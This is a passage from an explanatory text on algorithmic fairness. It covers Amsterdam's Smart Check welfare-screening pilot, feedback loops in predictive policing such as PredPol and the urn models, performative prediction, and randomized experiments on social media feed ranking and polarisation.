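Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and others, who were already less likely to be wrongly flagged. The city hadn't checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing two large groups could still leave women with a migration background, for instance, worse off.

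The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own accounts put the start in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Only this stage could show how the model affected the city's workload and current applicants.

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Investigations increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and they were about as likely to find a problem as under the old process. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

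The final evaluation was more favourable, according to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform. It found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The finding of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. If investigations rose and about the same proportion were mistaken, the number of mistaken investigations must also have risen. The city may have counted false positives at a different point, such as after the enforcement officer's first check.

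The journalists' account seems better documented, because they published their data and code. Data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they sent the city their tests. City staff ran the tests and returned totals for each group at each stage, with and without reweighting. The journalists had to trust these numbers, which showed no sign of manipulation. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, including its original split of cases into training and test data.

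### Why did the bias come back?

More than half of the model's training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model can distinguish between cases equally well in both settings and still give far worse results in practice.

For example, suppose a model flags half of the applications worth investigating and 30% of the others, roughly as the first version of Smart Check did.

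| Per 1,000 applications | 50% worth investigating | 7% worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 250 | 35 |
| Wrongful flags | 150 | 279 |
| Precision (correct flags ÷ all flags) | 63% | 11% |

In the second setting, the model flags 314 applications for investigation, and nearly nine in ten of those flags are wrong. Caseworkers would have flagged about 70 applications.

The real pilot went better than this example, since its precision was close to the caseworkers'. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and many of those flags were mistaken, so the true base rate is unknown and may be lower. Still, the example shows how a model tuned on a half-and-half mix could increase investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks the likely cause was a threshold set too low. The city could easily have raised it.

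But a higher threshold would not necessarily change who gets the wrongful flags, so this explains the extra investigations better than it explains the reversal of the bias. The low base rate also means that the earlier choice between the false positive share and the false positive rate would have mattered less in use than it seemed to in the test data. If 8% of non-Dutch and 6% of Dutch applications were worth investigating, 92% and 94% of people would be blameless, and the two measures would be nearly equal.

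The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" was open to subjective interpretation, which affects the test as well as the training. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have a real problem. If investigators judge the Dutch cases correctly but also find fault with 10 harmless non-Dutch ones, they will record 60 wrongful flags on Dutch applicants and 50 on non-Dutch applicants. The investigators' bias against non-Dutch applicants would then make the model appear biased against Dutch ones. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the city's figures are not enough to rule it out.

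Chance could also account for some of the reversal. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, about 22% more women than men, as in the pilot. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 percentage point lower for women to 5 points higher, so a model with no bias could easily produce such a result. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same ratio would be barely statistically significant. Evaluators who compare groups by age, gender, nationality and parenthood will also tend to find a difference somewhere by chance.

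Finally, the reweighting may have overcorrected. The right amount of correction for the applicants of 2021 was not necessarily right for those of 2023. This could explain the result for Dutch nationals, but it is a less obvious explanation for women, because the city did not try to correct for gender. The result for women would have to be a side effect of the reweighting, like the one for parents.

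### The missing comparison group

A comparison group would have helped to separate these explanations, but Lighthouse Reports says the pilot completely replaced the old screening process. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications. These accounts could both be partly true, since the Algorithm Register's entry describes the model labelling an application first and an enforcement officer then checking the label. This check can identify a wrongful flag, but it doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

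The city could have asked caseworkers to record their own choice before they saw the model's. It could also have screened a random half of the applications in the old way, as Dane County did with its bail hearings. About 800 applications in each half would still be a small sample for measuring bias, but probably enough to detect a large rise in investigations.

Without either, nobody can say whether women would have fared better under the old process that summer. In the earlier data, caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. This similarity could be a coincidence, or something in the applications or in how investigators judged them may have produced the same pattern whether caseworkers or the model did the screening.

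### Who decided what was fair?

Amsterdam's officials consulted widely but chose between fairness measures themselves, whereas Rahwan's society-in-the-loop would leave that choice to society. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and represented people on benefits, did not.

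Officials presented the plan to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings the council was still not persuaded, and in March 2022 it concluded that the city should stop. It thought treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the intrusion disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

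The city dropped age and some other variables, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have approved the plan. "There was too much emotion in that group," he said. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said everyone on the council had opposed the plan, partly because of the risk of a discriminatory computer system.

Consultation could therefore change the model's inputs, but it did not determine whether the city would build one. The city now includes the project in Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, which credits the council with "valuable input". Elected politicians had little more influence at first. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked.

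The city went ahead with the project for more than a year after the Participation Council's advice, and stopped it when the pilot went badly. This timing casts doubt on Open Research Amsterdam's further suggestion that the Participation Council's concerns led to the end of the project. Earlier in November, De Zwart had recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had sufficiently shown that it was necessary or useful. The city council endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

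A study of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK suggests that officials might have misjudged recipients' interests without asking them. Participants chose between a slower decision on benefits by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. People on benefits were more reluctant to accept the AI than people who were not, and those not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid for accurate guesses (Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025)). These were hypothetical choices about who gets a benefit, made in other countries, so they are weak evidence of how Amsterdam's recipients would weigh a risk of investigation. But they do suggest that it is risky to rely on the average resident's opinion.

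Not everyone who worked on Smart Check accepted that it had failed. De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and the alderman stopped because he could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No pilot, however large, can provide that certainty. *The Fairness Handbook* advises developers to agree with stakeholders on how much bias should trigger action, though it says there is no accepted method for setting such thresholds. With a threshold, the city could have made the pilot large enough to test whether the model's bias stayed below it, as the Swedish researchers did for breast screening.

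Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a choice, since it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. This is a fair criticism of stopping because of bias, but it doesn't justify keeping the model. A system that increases investigations without finding problems more often has failed at its main task, even if it is no more biased than the caseworkers.

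The critics also disputed the model's purpose. IJmker wondered whether the money, roughly €535,000 by the city's estimate, could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to benefits but never apply. In the handbook's terms, that would be an assistive intervention, where the main error is missing someone who qualifies.

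Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process. By mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

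## Predictive policing: a system that helps produce its own evidence

Amsterdam's model learned from the results of past investigations. Software that forecasts crime often keeps retraining on new police records. If its forecasts determine where officers patrol, and patrols affect which crimes enter the records, then its forecasts influence the data it later trains on. An accuracy test that uses the same records may not detect this feedback loop.

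### From past crimes to patrol boxes

Place-based crime prediction forecasts where crimes will happen, not who will commit them. The best-known product is PredPol, from a US company of the same name. Its founders and their colleagues published the algorithm in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). The software divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, calculates a crime rate for each one from the past year's records, and shows officers the boxes with the highest rates. The formula comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely:

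λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected crime rate in a box at time t, and μ is the box's long-term background rate. Each past crime in the box, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the expected rate. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the increase fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 expected crimes today, and a burglary a week ago adds about 0.010.

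The formula uses no information about race or income, but it treats police records as if they were a count of crime. Someone who comes home to a broken window will probably call the police whether or not officers patrol the area. But drug possession usually enters the records only if an officer finds it, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers spend their time.

### The Oakland simulation

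In *To predict and serve?* (2016, republished by the AI Incident Database), Kristian Lum and William Isaac measured the gap between police records and drug crime. To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

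The estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations as in the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

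This shows that biased records lead to biased forecasts, but it does not show a feedback loop, because the forecasts had no effect on the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and those for the rest of the city then kept widening. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can show that a loop is possible but not how strong a real one would be.

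Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. She also pointed out that the second simulation would work the same way if the original records were accurate. A more damaging objection is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime.

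### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in district A or B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends an officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. In the simplest version, residents report nothing, so only the district the officer visits can gain a ball that day.

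Suppose an officer has a 10% chance per day of finding a crime in whichever district they visit, but the records start at 6 for A and 4 for B. The officer goes to A 60% of the time. The daily chance of a new record is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% in A and 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% in B. New records are expected in the same ratio as the old ones, so the expected split stays at 60–40 instead of moving towards 50–50. After 1,000 recorded crimes, the expected totals are 600 and 400.

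Chance can move the split in either direction, especially early on. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that District A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts, in this case Beta(6, 4). District A has about a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of the patrols, and only about a 20% chance of ending up with between 45% and 55%. In an ordinary random sample of 1,000 crimes, a 60–40 split would be strong evidence that A had more crime, but here it mostly reflects the first few records.

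The imbalance grows if the police send every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. Nobody visits B, so its count stays at 4. After 10 discoveries, A has 16 of the 20 recorded crimes (80%), and after 90 it has 96 of 100. PredPol is closer to this rule than to proportional patrols, since only the boxes with the highest forecasts get extra attention.

Even when police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime, a small real difference in crime between two areas can lead to a large difference in patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B will eventually receive all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime. A visit to B is slightly more likely to produce a record, and each record brings more visits, so B's share of patrols keeps growing.

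"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. If we ignore chance, the two counts are related by

B / 4 = (A / 6)^r

where r is B's crime rate divided by A's. With r = 1.1, B would reach 90% of the records only after trillions of crimes, so no city would ever see it happen. With r = 2, it would take about 800 crimes, and B's fair share would be 67%. A loop of this kind is therefore a practical danger mainly where crime rates differ a lot, or where something else speeds it up.

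Discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop because each new discovery then makes up more of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. In the simulation, every ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Within 1,000 days, the urn was sending essentially all patrols to one area, which had 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug use.

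### Discounting what patrols find

The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discount a discovery according to how likely the police were to be there. When an officer finds a crime in A, the record enters the data with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and vice versa. With patrols split 60–40, the daily chance of a new record is:

- in A, 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.4%
- in B, 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 2.4%

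Districts with equal crime rates now add records at equal rates, so the split moves towards 50–50. If officers found crime on 11% of visits to B, new records would arrive in the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

This method discards most of the discoveries. An older method from survey statistics keeps them all and divides each area's count by the probability of a police visit there. Six discoveries in A and four in B become 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 and 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10.

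A police force could filter the records in this way without changing the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter in simulations of PredPol's algorithm, and the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle around that ratio.

The correction works only if every place has some chance of being patrolled and the police know that chance. If every patrol goes to A, the police can't learn anything about B by adjusting A's records. The correction also assumes that officers on patrol find crime in proportion to its true rate. If they stop and search twice as many people per hour in A as in B, the corrected records will still exaggerate A's crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if records do not track true crime.

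### Do victims' reports break the loop?

According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it leaves out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Its product focuses on offences such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. Of reported crime in general, victims or witnesses report around 80% and police on the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

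Ensign and colleagues include victims' reports in a second version of the urn model and conclude that reports can weaken runaway feedback but not entirely remove it. The table uses their equation to show how much feedback remains when one district has twice as much crime as its neighbour and should get 66.7% of the patrols. It assumes that victims report crime at the same rate in both districts.

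| Share of records that come from patrols | District's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 71% | 84% |
| 37% | 73% |
| 6% | 67.5% |
| 0% | 66.7% |

If patrols supply only 6% of the records, the remaining error is less than 1 percentage point. If the two districts have equal crime, accurate reports will eventually correct an unequal start. The objection is therefore strong for burglary, but it does not hold for drug possession, where the top rows are more realistic. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that the designers of a field trial in Pittsburgh chose to predict homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby.

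The weak point is the assumption that people report crime equally everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated a city based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia. Differences in reporting moved the predicted hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts where people reported more. For example, if two districts have equal crime but victims report 80% of it in one and 40% in the other, the records will show twice as much crime in the first. This error occurs even without feedback, and the correction for patrols would not remove it. Residents of the district that reports less are harmed by too little policing rather than too much.

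### When a model changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank forecasts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A chatbot trained on users' approval may also change what those users approve of.

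Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result when an institution uses a model with settings θ. A model's "performative risk" is its average prediction error on the data that its own use produces. They distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this model's use produces. Retraining it returns the same model.
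- A model is *optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest possible, counting the effect that each candidate model would have on the data.

A hypothetical town would have 100 burglaries a month without extra patrols. The police assign patrols according to a forecast, and the patrols prevent one burglary for every two predicted. A forecast of 100 leads to 50 burglaries. After retraining, the model forecasts 50, and 75 burglaries occur. The next forecast is 75, and 62.5 occur. The forecasts settle at 66.7, where they match the outcome. If the patrols instead prevented one burglary for each one predicted, the forecasts would alternate between 100 and 0.

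Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. γ is the loss function's minimum curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. With squared error and a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the data must move less than the forecast does. In the town, ε is 0.5 in the version that settles and 1 in the version that alternates. If the condition or either assumption about the loss fails, retraining may never converge.

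In the urn with equal crime and no reports, ε is also 1, because each district's share of new records equals its share of patrols. Every split is therefore stable. At a 60–40 split, the forecasts match the new records perfectly, but A still gets 50% more patrols than B for the same amount of crime. So accuracy at a stable point shows only that the forecasts agree with the data they helped to produce.

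Optimal models can also cause harm. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formula also works for borrowers. Suppose that 70% of a high-risk group and 30% of a low-risk group would default if forecasts had no influence, and that more extreme forecasts push the groups' default rates further apart. If the strength of this effect, ε, is 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become 77% and 23%. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because defaults are easier to predict. It also causes more of the high-risk group to default than the stable model does.

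Retraining doesn't even guarantee good predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can be far from optimal in performative risk. The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. But a neighbourhood that has lost trust in the police might keep reporting less crime even after the police return to their earlier patrols.

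### The Los Angeles trials

The theory shows that a feedback loop can arise, but its size in practice depends on how patrols affect crime and records. The main field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a human crime analyst both chose twenty boxes on a map per shift, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. Mohler and colleagues counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles over 510 days.

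They also recorded how many crimes occurred in the boxes that officers didn't see. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1%, compared with 1.0% for boxes chosen at random. A simple map of the past week's crimes would have captured 2.9%. In a similar test in two districts of Kent, in England, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of the crimes, and the analyst's 6.8% and 4.0%. This is good evidence that the algorithm predicted recorded property crime better than the analysts did, though more than nine in ten crimes happened outside the boxes.

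The evidence that it reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues calculated the widely quoted 7.4% reduction from the relationship between crime and the time officers spent in the algorithm's boxes. Nobody randomised that time; officers went to the boxes when they were free. A day with many crimes brings more emergency calls, which leave officers less free time. Patrol time would therefore be lower when crime was higher, even if the patrols prevented nothing.

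Comparing the randomly assigned days avoids this problem, and the published counts show very little difference. Foothill had 5.6 of these crimes a day with either map. North Hollywood had 8.7 on the algorithm's days and 8.9 on the analyst's, and Southwest had 8.4 on both. A trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few per cent. Five of the seven researchers also had ties to PredPol, two as co-founders and three as advisory board members.

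The trial offers one clue about feedback. When officers in Southwest used the algorithm's map, the share of crimes inside the map's boxes fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. Deterrence would lower this share, and officers finding extra crimes would raise it. The fall suggests that finding extra crimes did not outweigh deterrence for these offences, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm learned from one set of records that included crimes from both kinds of day. Any distortion that built up would affect its forecasts on all of them. The algorithm also kept choosing the same places, so the effects of any loop would fall on the same few streets. After 30 days, 62% of its boxes were still on the map, compared with 3% of the analyst's.

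### Who was arrested?

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the Los Angeles data to test whether the algorithm had changed who was arrested. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The study found no significant difference between days with the algorithm and days without it in the proportions of arrestees who were Black, Latino or white. The total number of arrests in each division was about the same or slightly lower on days with the algorithm.

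Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes as on days when analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were no higher there than in the analysts' boxes, and in Foothill they were lower (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

This adjustment would hide the kind of loop that Lum and Isaac describe. The analysis covers all types of crime, including those that officers discover themselves. If patrols find more drug offences and make an arrest for each, the ratio of arrests to recorded crimes can stay the same even though both go up. Arrests and recorded crimes would have to be counted from different sources before the ratio could be used to tell whether officers were simply responding to more crime.

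The study also compares an algorithm with an analyst who used much the same police data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether arrests under either were fair. It also doesn't cover stops and searches that end without an arrest, and only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public lead to an arrest. Their conclusion that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" under these conditions is stronger than a non-significant difference can support. They are more pessimistic about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as data.

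### Independent checks

Independent evaluations have been less encouraging. A randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. The think tank contrasts this with early reports from Atlanta, where crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that had adopted PredPol. Those reports compared crime over time, without random assignment. The Shreveport result does not show that PredPol's predictions were wrong, because the trial used a different model and a forecast can be accurate without reducing crime.

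Journalists at The Markup (2021) analysed where PredPol sent police. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, a paper from August 2026, summarises their finding that neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white often received many times more predictions than others. This is strong evidence of unequal targeting in practice, which the Oakland study could only simulate. But it doesn't show how many of the predictions were correct, or whether feedback increased the inequality.

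### Looking for a loop in live data

Recent research still relies mostly on simulation. *FairSense* (2025) simulates how a system's fairness changes over time, and one of its cases is a crime model that sends extra police to the 50 locations where it forecasts the most crime. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates Baltimore, patrols are spread less evenly among neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. The study measures accuracy as the share of all crimes that are detected, which can't be calculated outside a simulation because nobody knows the total number of crimes.

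Other researchers work with the records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares areas with similar crime patterns to find unusual levels of reporting. It cautions that a discrepancy is not an estimate of missing crime. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting changes in a data stream that were caused by the predictions themselves. Neither approach replaces an outside measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, because police records alone can't show whether there was more crime or more police attention.

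A police force could measure the loop more directly with an experiment. It would take 200 boxes with similar forecasts, choose 100 at random for extra patrols, and record separately what victims report and what officers find. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Recorded incidents | Extra patrols | No extra patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by victims | 80 | 100 |
| Found by officers | 50 | 20 |
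| Total | 130 | 120 |

Here the patrols appear to prevent a fifth of the crimes that victims report, while officers find two and a half times as many incidents. Because these changes partly offset each other, the total rises by only 8%. Software trained on the total would raise its forecasts for the patrolled boxes, even though fewer people there had become victims. Repeating the experiment over several months, with separate data for the two groups, would show whether the difference in forecasts kept growing. A survey of victims would still be necessary, in case the patrols had changed people's willingness to call the police.

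### Current use and the law

Police forces still use forecasts of this kind. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the knife-crime model used by West Midlands Police in England as an example, and lists feedback loops and over-policing among the risks of such systems. *FairSense* cites a survey by the US National Institute of Justice in which over 70% of agencies reported using predictive crime maps. That figure is hard to interpret because a "predictive" map can be anything from a plot of last week's burglaries to software like PredPol.

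Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a particular person will offend. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so it does not stop police from sending patrols to areas that an algorithm has chosen.

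## Social media feeds: experiments on people who affect one another

A social media platform's ranking algorithm chooses which posts each user sees first, largely by predicting which will get the most engagement (clicks, likes and comments). Critics worry that engagement is a poor measure of what is good for users, and that ranking by it promotes hostile political posts. These posts might increase affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party).

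As in predictive policing, the system can change its own inputs, in this case the posts it ranks, because people who want an audience learn what the algorithm promotes. A platform can easily give a random sample of its users a different feed, but those users still read what everybody else writes.

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta allowed academics to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen, consenting users with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

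People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw 15% more political content and less uncivil content. They saw 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, which made up about 5% of their feed, compared with about 3% of the ranked feed.

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a blog post about the experiments, Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations either way. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) He compares this with a rise in affective polarisation of about 1.1 standard deviations in the US over 40 years. The experiment lasted three months, but people answered the survey after about six weeks on average.

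This is strong evidence that changing one person's feed for six weeks has little effect on how that person feels about the other party. Two other Facebook experiments from the same collaboration, which removed reshared posts and showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, gave similar results for polarisation. In July 2026 the collaboration reported in *Science Advances* that untrustworthy content was rare for most users and that removing it did not measurably change beliefs. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warns that technology companies may use this result to clear themselves of blame.

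### Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed the ranked feed during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures affected the comparison group, which used the ranked feed, but Guess and colleagues did not report them.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset to look for the effect of these measures. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, until March. They argue that this could explain a considerable part of the main finding about misinformation, that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

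The emergency measures probably can't explain the whole difference between the feeds. If they caused the entire 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained 0.59 / 0.76 = 78% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, or 22% less. This calculation is rough because the two research groups measured untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the measures reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24%.

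In their original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is correct, but it omits the fact that the system changed halfway through the experiment. Researchers who compare a chronological feed with "the algorithm" need to specify which algorithm they tested.

The dispute matters less for the null result on attitudes, because the average participant answered the survey on 5 November, six weeks after 24 September and only a couple of days into the period that Bagchi and colleagues identify. But according to Cunningham, Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before then, so the experiment may still have tested an unusually mild version of the feed.

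Bagchi and colleagues also note that researchers register their plans in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed, much like the cars with "defeat devices" in Rahwan's essay. Nothing suggests that Meta made the 2020 changes because it was being studied, but outsiders still don't know when most of them took effect.

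### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers can avoid depending on a company by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024 and reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

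The extension intercepted each user's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

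| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals only just exclude zero. The two results point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, so chance is a less likely explanation for the pair than for either alone. But a 23% increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91% decrease, which is odd. Either the effect isn't proportional to exposure, or the estimates are too imprecise to show that it is.

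Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment, so they can't tell how long the change in warmth lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but the difference was gone by the final survey.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or get one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that expressed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible outlets with varied political leanings.

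On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. This effect is statistically significant but small, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. Participants spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported somewhat worse experiences overall. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the study counted only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The final survey got 3,739 responses. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change feeds in mobile apps.

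### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used X's existing option to switch between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

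Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one in which some people switched the ranking algorithm on and another in which some switched it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

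Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The experiment's size alone doesn't explain this, because the published result implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06 on the same index, which excludes a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal positions. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected affective polarisation or party loyalty.

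Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people chose to follow explain this. X's algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts in their chronological feeds if they later switched the algorithm off.

This explanation fits the data but isn't certain. The people who could switch the algorithm on had previously chosen the chronological feed, which isn't X's default, and they may react differently to what they see. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the results, but it can't account for unrecorded differences such as personality. The study also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had.

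### Why the results differ

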